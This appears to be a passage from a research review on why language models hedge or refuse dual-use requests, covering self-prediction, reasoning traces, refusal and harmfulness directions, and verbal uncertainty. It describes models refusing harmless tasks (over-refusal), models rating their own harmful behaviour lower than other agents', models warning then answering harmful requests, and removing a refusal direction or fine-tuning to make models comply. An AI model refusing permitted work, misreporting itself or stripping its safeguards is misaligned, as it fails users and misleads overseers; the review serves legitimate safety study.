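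Those changes show how common hedged answers were. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. Only partial refusals switch labels under the stricter rule, so at least 289 of its 900 replies were partial refusals. Its error counts, d′ and c are consistent with about 359 refusals in total, full and partial, so at least 80% of what the main analysis calls refusals were partial. For Sonnet 4, the share was more than half. Gondil's study therefore largely measures whether models can predict a hedged answer, although Gondil doesn't describe it that way.

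GPT-5.2 correctly predicted about 304 refusals, but at least 289 of them turned out to be partial, so it anticipated at most about 15 full refusals and missed at least 40. Full refusals may really have been the hardest for it to predict, but unreliable labels seem more likely. Gondil spot-checked 100 replies and reports full agreement only for clearly safe requests.

We learn least about the requests closest to dual-use. If Sonnet 4 fully or partially refused only 0.3% of borderline requests, any hedging on the rest must have been partial compliance. Gondil groups partial compliance with full answers in the main analysis and doesn't report how often it occurred.

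Models can also describe their rules in advance, which should be a good test of the category explanation. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request and compared these policies with the models' behaviour. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.25, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.29, GPT-4.1 0.55 and o4-mini 0.80. However, o4-mini gave no usable policy for 29% of the categories and sometimes refused to describe one.

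These low scores are weak evidence against the category explanation, because a model can learn to follow a rule without learning to state it. Mittal's scoring also handles hedges poorly. The questions prompt models to state when they would "partially comply", but the scoring turns each policy into a prediction of refusal or compliance. A long reply with no refusal phrase counts as compliance, so a vague answer that omits the figures without saying so is scored the same as full help.

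### Knowledge of itself or of chatbots in general

Gondil suggests that accurate self-prediction means safety training has created representations of harm that the model can query. Supporting this would require showing that a model predicts its own refusals better than an outsider could. The study doesn't make that comparison, and an outsider could probably predict the refusals well using the rule based on harm levels.

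*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares models' predictions with actual behaviour, for behaviours other than hedging. It used nine evaluations to measure how often 12 model configurations did things like misuse a tool or abandon a correct answer under pushback. The models then predicted those rates, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for "capable AI agents in general".

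| What the model received and whom it was asked about | Correlation with the model's real behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation; itself | 0.04 |
| The exact test questions; itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions; AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions; the average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage in predicting its behaviour. Models also reported rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A model that rates its own caution may therefore describe how it should behave more than how it does. None of the nine evaluations is a plain test of refusal, and several involve long tasks that are hard to forecast from their opening, so the weak correlations may not carry over to refusal. The lack of a self-advantage seems more likely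 to carry over, because models agree widely about which requests are clearly harmful.

Other evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict that behaviour better than another model's explanations do, even when the other model is stronger. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have an advantage in modelling themselves, but attributes it to the concepts each model has learned and doesn't treat it as proof that a model inspects its own processing. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access to internal states is possible for certain tasks but isn't reliable. They cite a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted other models'.

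### Warnings in the visible reasoning

Researchers can look for doubt in a reasoning model's chain of thought without asking the model about it. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests, and examined the reasoning that led to unsafe answers. In nearly 80% of these cases in their main analysis, the model had noted the risk and answered anyway.

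In five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, 57% to 59% of those answers followed what Mao and colleagues call the "warning" pattern, in which the model adds a disclaimer and then gives the harmful content. Another 37% to 41% involved benign reframing, in which the model reasons that the request has an innocent purpose, such as that the user could be a student. The rest came from mistakes in logic.

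The warnings are full answers with caveats, and they fit the conflict explanation because the model registers the risk but answers anyway. They are better evidence for it than the execution failures in Uppaal and colleagues' study, because the model wrote down the risk before it answered and without a prompt about safety. A style explanation is still possible, since a model may write warnings in both its reasoning and its reply whenever a topic sounds dangerous. Benign reframing looks more like uncertainty about the user, although the reasoning could be a rationalization of a reply that was already likely. The prompts were harmful and the analysis covers only unsafe answers, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary dual-use requests.

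### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning of this kind affects the final reply. They looked for points in four open models' notes where the text shifted from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. They cut the notes off just before and just after each shift and generated 100 final replies from each cutoff. If the shift matters, the refusal rate should differ between the two cutoffs.

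Only 15% to 34% of the reasoning traces contained a shift, and 71% to 92% of the shifts had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the replies were already going one way, so most of what looks like deliberation comes too late to affect whether the model refuses. When a shift did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the replies in the direction the text implied.

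The result is less conclusive for hedged answers. Ri and colleagues sorted final replies only into refusals and compliance. If a sentence in the notes turned a full answer about fireworks into a high-level one, both answers would probably count as compliance, and the sentence would be recorded as having no effect. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on dual-use requests and label the form of each reply.

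*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also finds little exploration. It argues that trying out a harmful line of reasoning and then returning from it would help most on ambiguous prompts, but that current reasoning models rarely do this and often act as a "rubber-stamp" for caution. The labels in *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning traces, could allow a more precise study of hedges because they distinguish sentences where the model tries to work out what the user wants from sentences where it weighs ethical principles without having decided. If hedged answers followed the first kind of sentence more often than full answers and refusals did, that would favour the uncertainty explanation.

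When a model writes out a comparison of two readings of a prompt, that text may not be the process that produced its decision. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model, which classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, that deliberately separates the decision from the written reasoning. A teacher model writes out the strongest harmless reading of a prompt, the strongest harmful one, and a comparison. The guard model learns to decide from internal representations of those steps without writing anything, and it reconstructs the text only on request.

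The reasons a model gives in its final reply are even weaker evidence, because they vary greatly between models. Li and colleagues found that, on the same unsafe requests, Claude Opus 4.6 justified 92% of its refusals in ethical terms, while GPT-4o gave no reason for 92% of its refusals. This doesn't show that GPT-4o made no ethical assessment, and a hedge that mentions doubt about the user is no more reliable as evidence of the model's reasoning.

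### What a stated doubt can establish

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for treating a self-report as introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and it must come from a representation of those states, not just from ordinary processing. In one experiment that others had taken as evidence of introspection, they found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. A model's estimate that the firework user is 50% likely to be harmless would fail the first condition if an outsider could get the same number from the prompt alone.

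The uncertainty explanation doesn't require introspection, however. A stated estimate of 50% shows that the model can work out from the request that the purpose is unclear, but not that it does so when it is simply answering. Researchers should also ask for separate numbers for the chance of harm and its severity, which Gondil's single harm rating combines.

Stated reasons are easier to test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) treat an explanation as a prediction of how the model would respond to a different prompt. They edit the prompt, sample new replies and count a predicted change as confirmed if the rate of the behaviour shifts by at least 50 percentage points. If a model says it left out the figures because it couldn't tell what they were for, stating a purpose should change how often it includes them. A reason that fails this test is probably wrong,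 but passing shows only that the reply depends on the stated purpose, which a category rule could also explain.

A model's internal activity can also show a concern that its reply does not. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translates a model's internal activity into words while the model reads medical requests. Safety concerns appeared in these descriptions for 11 of 14 unsafe requests that the model went on to refuse, and for none of 20 harmless ones. They also appeared for six unsafe requests that the model answered, with no later sign of refusal in its internal activity or its reply. Those six answers gave no hint of the concern, but six cases are too few to generalise from.

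## What probes show about recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Most research on the internal states behind safety behaviour is about refusals, not hedged answers. It is still relevant to hedging because every explanation except the style explanation requires the model to detect harm, or at least the type of request, before it answers.

### One direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that one direction in the residual stream controls whether a chat model refuses. The direction is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, taken at the last token before the reply. Removing this direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

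Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) replicated this result in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. When they removed the direction from Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 68% to 20%. Their "attack success" rate rose from 32% to 80%, but it is just 100% minus the refusal rate, so a vague answer full of warnings would count as a success. We therefore can't tell how many of the prompts the model stopped refusing got full answers and how many got hedged ones.

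Because the models refused most of the harmful requests, the direction could also represent harm, and later researchers often assumed that it did. If they were right, a model that didn't refuse would have represented the request as harmless, so recognised harm would be unlikely to explain a hedged answer.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful requests that it answers. The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, all small, open and several generations old.

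A chat model receives the user's words inside a template that ends with a few special tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template. The model can attend to the whole request at both positions, yet leaving out the special tokens lowered the refusal rate on plainly harmful instructions from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2.

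At each position and layer, the researchers computed the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then gave each new request, with activations h, a cluster score:

s(h) = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of answered harmless)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way. A request with a similarity of 0.7 to the first average and 0.4 to the second scores 0.3, which places it with the refused harmful requests. A negative score would place a request with the answered harmless ones.

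| Request | Average score at the end of the instruction | Average score at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Negative, with the harmless requests | Positive, with the refused requests |
| Harmful but answered | Positive, with the harmful requests | Negative, with the answered requests |

The first position therefore seems to carry mainly information about harm, and the second mainly information about refusal. In Llama 2, the refusal pattern appeared only in the later layers.

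The choice of prompts could explain part of this. The refused harmless requests came from *XSTest*, and the harmless average included other *XSTest* questions, so similar wording may have put the refused requests on the harmless side. But wording can't explain why they change sides a few tokens later. The evidence on harmful requests is weaker. The paper's appendix indicates that the researchers selected the answered ones separately for each position. For the earlier position, they could use requests that the model answered only when the template tokens were missing, and the model would normally refuse some of these.

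A plot for Llama 2 gives a fairer comparison because it shows both scores for each request, averaged over the layers. The harmless requests Llama 2 refused had low harm scores. Many, but not all, of the harmful requests it answered had positive harm scores.

One of the refused questions was "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" If a model can refuse such a question while its harm signal is low, it could presumably also add a warning or leave something out while that signal is low. The style explanation and some versions of the category explanation depend on this being possible. The harmful requests that Llama 2 answered despite a positive harm score fit the version of the conflict explanation in which a judgement isn't reflected in the text. Neither group contains hedged answers, so the comparison makes these explanations more plausible for hedging but doesn't test them.

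### A question about harm

Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the end of the instruction. They computed a refusal direction in the same way, from refused and answered requests at the end of the template. In Llama 2 the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

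Both directions can cause refusals, so a refusal rate can't show what each one represents. The researchers added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right reply is "No", which is also a word used to refuse. Pushing the model along the harm direction should change its reply to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction should leave the reply as "No".

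The models mostly behaved that way. With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. So the harmfulness direction affects the model's stated judgement, while the refusal direction seems to affect mainly the form of its reply.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the template. The refusal direction could therefore have pushed the model to write "No" regardless of its judgement of harm. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect on Qwen2 when they added it only to the tokens before the question. That result is arguably better evidence for their conclusion than the main comparison, since both directions were added to the same tokens and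 only the harmfulness direction changed the judgement. However, the refusal direction was taken from the template and might simply not work at other tokens.

The word "could" also limits what the test can show about dual-use requests. A question about igniting fireworks could cause harm, and a model can answer yes to that with full confidence without any information about who is asking. Asking separately about the likelihood and the severity of harm would allow a finer test of whether steering can change one answer without changing the other.

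Qwen2 also appears to represent what kind of harm a request involves, as well as how harmful it is, and a category rule could use that information. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of risk. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal direction. They then tried to make the model call requests in that category harmless by subtracting different harmfulness directions. This worked in 100% of cases with the category's own direction or the one for adult content, 52% with the average over all categories, and 32% with the one for political campaigning.

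### A detector built on the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages, across all layers, the cluster score at the end of the instruction and labels a request harmful if the average is positive. They needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set it up. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The table shows how often each correctly classified requests that the chat models had handled wrongly.

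| Requests and detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused, Latent Guard | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| Harmless but refused, Llama Guard 3 | 84.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmful but answered, Latent Guard | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmful but answered, Llama Guard 3 | 45.5% | 37.3% | 59.4% |

The first row supports the claim that models often refuse requests that they internally represent as harmless. The third row, which covers harmful requests that the models answered, is much weaker evidence than the paper's conclusions suggest. Random guessing would label half of those requests harmful, so Latent Guard did little better than chance on Llama 3 and Qwen2. It clearly detected harm in most of the requests only for Llama 2. The newer models may not have internally represented many of their requests as harmful, or Latent Guard may have missed the signal.

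Latent Guard also did poorly on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught only about a third of the unsafe inputs. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% but wrongly flagged nearly two-thirds of the safe ones. On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version caught between 20.0% and 50.9% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples (such as 50) from the relevant category raised this to between 83.3% and 94.7%.

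The researchers changed only the average they compared each text with between those two results, so a score of zero can't be a fixed point at which Qwen2 is in doubt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero may not be the right threshold, because the clusters are probably fuzzy and overlapping.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores barely changed. Training can evidently change how a model responds to a harmful request without much changing how it registers the harm. In safe-completion training, a model might similarly keep its harm signal while learning to give a high-level answer where it used to refuse. That would fit the category explanation, but nobody can check it on GPT-5 without access to its activations.

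### How far the separation holds

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same separation between harm and refusal in five model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Before the reply begins, the separation is clearest in Llama and Gemma and least clear in Mistral and Qwen. Even in Qwen2.5, the harm and refusal directions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.17 in most layers.

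The similarity between the two directions also varies with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, they are most alike around layer 12 and least alike in layers 20 to 28. Zhao and colleagues got their highest refusal rates on Llama 3 by steering at layers 9 and 11, close to where the Llama 3.1 directions are most alike. Adding the harmfulness direction may therefore cause refusals partly because it overlaps with the refusal direction at that depth. This makes the question about harm useful, because overlap with the refusal direction wouldn't make the model answer "Certainly".

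Chua and colleagues also computed harm and refusal directions from the reply, by averaging activations over its first 32 tokens. Some requests disguised a harmful purpose well enough that the harm signal was weak when the model finished reading them. The signal rose as the model wrote the harmful answer, but only moderately when the disguise was computer code.

If the harm signal rose as a model approached the firework figures, the rise could have caused the model to leave them out. It could equally reflect text the model had already written, with no effect on what comes next. An average over 32 tokens can't show which explanation is right, because it covers only the first sentence or two.

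How well harm and refusal separate during the reply also differs between models. At layer 27, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 in Qwen2.5, compared with 0.27 in Llama 3.1. Chua and colleagues say the separation replicates cleanly in all five families, but it is far from clean in Qwen's later layers.

HARC is a training method that ties the harm and refusal signals together. It pushes both up on harmful requests and down on harmless ones, and sets no target for anything in between. A model trained this way would be useful for testing whether partial answers depend on a strong harm signal combined with a weak refusal signal. If they do, HARC should turn many of them into refusals. Chua and colleagues found that over-refusal on *XSTest* fell from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, but this result doesn't show how HARC affected partial answers to dual-use requests.

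### Refusals of harmless tasks

If a single refusal direction accounted for every cautious reply, refusals of harmless requests should lie along it too. To test this, Maskey and colleagues compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless tasks applied to sensitive text, such as translating a sentence that asks how to make chlorine gas at home.

In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations grouped mainly by task. The refused translation prompts lay close to the answered translation prompts rather than to the refused harmful ones. Silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher for better-separated groups, peaked at 0.45 for separating the tasks and at 0.17 for separating refused from answered prompts within a task.

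They also computed a refusal direction for each task and asked how much of the resulting set a single direction could capture.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is decisive only for Llama. The evidence in the first version of their study was also narrow, since all 48 over-refusals came from sentiment analysis and translation. An extended version covers twelve tasks and 233 over-refusals, but 155 of those came from keyword identification.

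In the extended version, Llama refused 36.7% of the harmless translation prompts and 24.0% of those asking for keywords, but only 1.6% of those asking it to label parts of speech. The sets of texts differed in size, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, there is no obvious reason to be much more suspicious of someone who wants keywords than of someone who wants the nouns and verbs marked. Weidener and colleagues found a similar contrast between protein-design tasks, and both results suggest that refusals often depend on the type of task.

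The geometry affected how well interventions worked in Llama. Removing the general refusal direction cut refusals of harmless tasks from 55% to 25%, but it cut refusals of harmful requests even more, from 65% to 20%. Steering that took the task into account was more precise. It cut refusals of harmless tasks to 0% and refusals of harmful requests to 30%, so it still removed more than half of the correct refusals.

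Hedged answers vary more in form than refusals do. If refusals of harmless tasks already need several directions in one model, a single "hedging direction" covering warnings, missing figures and clarifying questions seems unlikely. Failing to find one wouldn't show that hedges lack an internal basis, because different tasks and forms of hedge could each have their own direction.

Maskey and colleagues' probe for telling the two kinds of refusal apart was almost perfect from the first layer, before the model had done much processing. They suspect that it detected differences in wording between the datasets.

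### What a small distance to the boundary means

Several of these studies use a threshold to turn a score into a decision. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on requests close to the threshold, and shows why it is risky to assume that the model was unsure about them.

Researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B the same requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in languages that are common online, such as English and German, but only 43.9% in rare ones, such as Amharic and Khmer. Yet a direction in the models' activations, computed from the common languages, also separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher along this direction than a randomly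 chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests in rare languages scored lower overall than those in common ones, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse.

Aziz and colleagues then trained a classifier on the activations and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language. If the classifier labelled a request harmful, they added the harm-related direction to the activations, and otherwise they removed it. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The next table shows the average distance between the classifier's score and its threshold. The last column shows how many of the unrefused harmful requests the classifier had labelled harmless.

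| Model | Harmful, newly refused | Harmful, still not refused | Harmless, newly refused | Harmless, still answered | Remaining failures due to classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.342 | 0.526 | 32.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.551 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 1.120 | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.703 | 49.7% |

In all three models, the wrongly handled requests lie closer to the threshold. Aziz and colleagues take this as a sign that ambiguity near the boundary contributes to both kinds of error.

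Much of the pattern probably follows from how the method works. When the classifier mislabels a harmless request, the method adds the direction that causes refusals, so the model is likely to refuse. Any decent classifier makes most of its mistakes near its threshold. The same reasoning applies to the harmful requests that the classifier missed. They make up nearly all of the remaining failures in Gemma, which is also the model where the remaining failures are closest to the threshold relative to the corrected requests. In Qwen, the classifier had labelled most of the remaining failures correctly, but the model didn't refuse them even with the direction added.

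The distance also comes from the researchers' classifier. If the threshold were at zero, a distance of 0.324 on the harmful side would convert to a probability of 58%. That would be the classifier's estimate that a request belongs with its harmful examples, not the model's estimate that helping the user would lead to harm.

A request could still score near the threshold because of something in the model. A middling score could reflect severity or uncertainty, as in the earlier example of a certain moderate harm and an even chance of a larger one. But a request to hack a government database is just as serious in Amharic as in English, and its purpose is just as clear, so neither severity nor doubt about the user's purpose can explain why the scores fall in rarer languages.

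Several explanations remain. The model may be less certain what the sentence means, which would be real uncertainty, but about meaning rather than harm. The harm signal may be weaker in a language the model rarely saw in training, even if the model isn't uncertain. Or the classifier may have had too few examples in that language, in which case the uncertainty comes from the classifier, not the model. Wang and colleagues' method, which compares many classifiers that fit the same examples, could test the last explanation.

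Aziz and colleagues measured activations at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal matters more than harm. Their "harmfulness" scores may therefore partly reflect refusal, and a weak refusal signal would unsurprisingly go with fewer refusals.

None of these requests was dual-use. The harmful ones came from collections of plainly harmful instructions and the harmless ones from everyday tasks. The researchers did test their classifiers on some less explicit material from Indonesia, and the classifiers performed worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. Dual-use requests might well lie near the threshold too, but we couldn't tell why from their position alone.

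### What two-way labels hide

All of these studies sort requests or replies into two groups, and the method determines which group a hedged answer falls into. Zhao and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, such as "Sorry, I cannot". Aziz and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and Maskey and colleagues use GPT-4o. The table shows how each method would probably classify the forms of reply in the firework example.

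| Form of reply | Set phrases | GPT-4o-mini judge | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveated full answer | Answered, unless it contains a phrase | Answered | Answered |
| High-level answer without figures | Answered, unless it contains a phrase | Answered | Probably answered |
| Apology followed by partial help | Refused, if the apology matches | Answered | Unclear |
| Safer alternative only | Answered, unless it contains a phrase | Refused | Refused |
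| Clarifying question | Answered, unless it contains a phrase | Answered | Unclear |

GPT-5's firework reply, which apologised and then gave general information, could therefore count as a refusal in one study and an answer in another. A refusal direction built from such labels would mix different things in each study.

Averaging then hides the hedges further. Suppose, as a simplification, that two numbers describe each reply, and that full answers average (0, 0), refusals average (10, 0) and hedged answers average (6, 8). The second number distinguishes the hedges. If hedges make up 10% of the "answered" group, that group's average is (0.6, 0.8), and the direction from it to the refusals is (9.4, −0.8), which points almost entirely along the first number. Along that direction, scaled to length one, a typical hedge scores about 5.3 and a typical refusal about 10. The hedge would look like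 a weak refusal, and the second number would barely affect its score.

Splitting the "answered" group would solve that problem, but only if the data contain enough hedged answers. Most prompts in these studies are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so they give a model little reason to hedge deliberately. Aziz and colleagues also stopped each reply after 128 tokens, too early to see whether a longer answer would leave out the dangerous part. Their human reviewers agreed with the judge on 92.5% of 600 replies, and in 32 of the 45 disagreements the judge had called an answer a refusal. Some of those 32 may have been hedged answers, but the paper doesn't break them down.

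None of the four studies trains a probe on hedged answers as a separate class, or on requests labelled by how harmful people think they are or how much people disagree about that. Disagreement labels would be especially useful for training a probe to detect the model's doubt. If reviewers split evenly on some requests and agreed on others of similar severity, researchers could look for a signal that is strongest where the reviewers split. The researchers would then have to check whether the signal also predicts the model's hedges, because reviewers can disagree about a request without the model being uncertain.

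A simpler study could use the two scores that Zhao and colleagues compute for each request, one for harm and one for refusal. Researchers could give an open model dual-use requests, sort its replies by form, and plot the scores for each form. If the style explanation is right, caveated answers should have the same scores as full answers on the same topic. If the conflict explanation is right, partial answers should have a high harm score and a refusal score between those of full answers and refusals. If the category explanation is right, the scores should depend on the type of request and change little with the user's stated purpose. The uncertainty explanation has no clear implication for either score, so testing it would require a separate measure of doubt. Maskey and colleagues could start with their existing data, because their judge labelled direct and indirect refusals separately before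 the team merged the two groups.

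## What hedging about facts shows about wording and uncertainty

To test the uncertainty explanation, researchers need a measure of the model's doubt that doesn't depend on the wording of its replies. Such a measure is hard to get for doubt about harm, but several exist for doubt about facts. When a model writes "I think it was 1955", a researcher can compare the hedge with a separate measure of the model's uncertainty and check whether the date is correct.

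### Measuring the words and the uncertainty separately

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how doubtful a model's answers sounded and how much the answers varied in meaning. They used short factual questions from three datasets.

Verbal uncertainty is the doubt an answer's wording expresses. The researchers told the model to hedge if it was unsure, and a judge model scored each answer on its wording alone. A plain answer scores close to 0, and "I don't know" scores 1.

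Semantic uncertainty is uncertainty over meanings. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy of the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is a group's share of the answers, and the sum runs over the groups. One question asked when McDonald's sold 1 million burgers. Four of the ten answers were some form of "I don't know", three gave a date in the mid-1950s, and the other three each had a different meaning, which gives an entropy of 1.42. The entropy of ten answers can range from 0, when they all mean the same thing, to 2.30, when they all mean different things.

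Semantic entropy fails as a measure of uncertainty when a model consistently replies that it doesn't know. Llama 3.1 8B replied ten times that it didn't know which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding, so its semantic entropy was 0. The table shows the correlation between verbal and semantic uncertainty for each model and dataset.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
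| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The lowest correlations are partly an artefact of consistent refusals, which combine very doubtful wording with an entropy near 0. Llama 3.1 8B consistently declined to answer 31.0% of the PopQA questions. But it consistently declined only 3.2% of the NQ-Open questions, and the correlation there was still just 0.38. The wording therefore reflects the model's uncertainty to some extent, but it also depends a good deal on other things.

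Training may explain part of the gap. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes that training a model further after it has learned to predict text can make its stated confidence less accurate. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication, as the style explanation proposes for caveats about danger.

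### A direction for sounding unsure

Ji and colleagues then computed a difference-of-means direction for verbal uncertainty from activations at the last token of the questions that drew the most and least doubtful answers. Adding this direction during generation made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction computed from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets.

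The direction may have little to do with ordinary hedges. For their main intervention, the researchers built it from answers that scored at least 0.9 for verbal uncertainty and answers that scored at most 0.05. In the examples they gave the judge, an answer that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scores only 0.4, so the high-scoring group must have consisted almost entirely of replies like "I don't know". Like refusal directions, this direction was built without the answers in between.

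In the intervention, a detector flagged answers that were probably wrong. The researchers then added the direction with a strength equal to the gap between semantic and verbal uncertainty, up to a maximum. The table averages the results over the three datasets.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Wrong but hedged answers, after | Refusals to answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 0.34 → 0.55 |
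| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 0.60 → 0.76 |

Confident wrong answers became rarer in every model, but often because the model stopped answering. In Llama 3.1 8B they fell by 10.1 points, of which only 3.4 points came from wrong answers that gained a hedge and the rest from answers that became refusals. The rise in correlation is also less impressive than it looks, since the researchers chose the strength of the push to close the gap between the two measures.

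The experiment included the necessary control of testing random directions. On TriviaQA, random directions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's confident wrong answers by 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 for the real direction, so most of the benefit there came from disturbing the model in any direction. On NQ-Open, the real direction did much better than random ones, lowering confident wrong answers by 14.0 points compared with 5.0.

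### Features that turn "is" into "might"

In trivia, the model's doubt comes from gaps in its knowledge, whereas its doubt about a firework question comes from something the user left out. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) studied a case closer to the firework question. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the model should say the pencil *is* in the third. If it rules out only one, the model should say the pencil *might* be there.

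The model was too confident, and the degree depended on the answer format. When a missing premise made a story uncertain, the model still expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in a sentence, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, substitute networks that break an MLP's work into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They picked 20 features that were more active in the uncertain stories and pushed the model towards "might" or "could". Silencing these features cut correct answers to uncertain stories from 99% to 0%, while silencing the top 20 features for certainty changed nothing. They conclude that the model asserts by default and that a small set of features overrides this when the evidence is incomplete.

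Boosting the 20 features corrected up to 32 of 34 overconfident sentences. This isn't very surprising, since the researchers had selected the features partly for pushing the model towards "might". More informatively, the same boost turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know", and it also helped in Italian and Chinese. But it corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings.

The effect of the boost also depended on the question. In another test, the model answered 70 questions about probable events, such as starting a fire with kindling, and 70 about improbable ones, such as chopping a carrot with a sword. For probable events, some "somewhat certain" answers became "somewhat uncertain", the "very certain" answers did not change, and a stronger boost had no further effect. For improbable events, the answers became less certain as the boost increased, and some became "very uncertain".

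A feature that only inserted the word "might" should have affected both groups about equally. The features seem to interact with what the model has computed about the event, although answers about improbable events may have been easier to change. The judge model also counted some changes as uncertainty that weren't really doubt. For the carrot, "it's certainly possible" became "an unusual and impractical scenario", which is a comment on the idea. These results all come from one small model.

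### How often hedged answers are wrong

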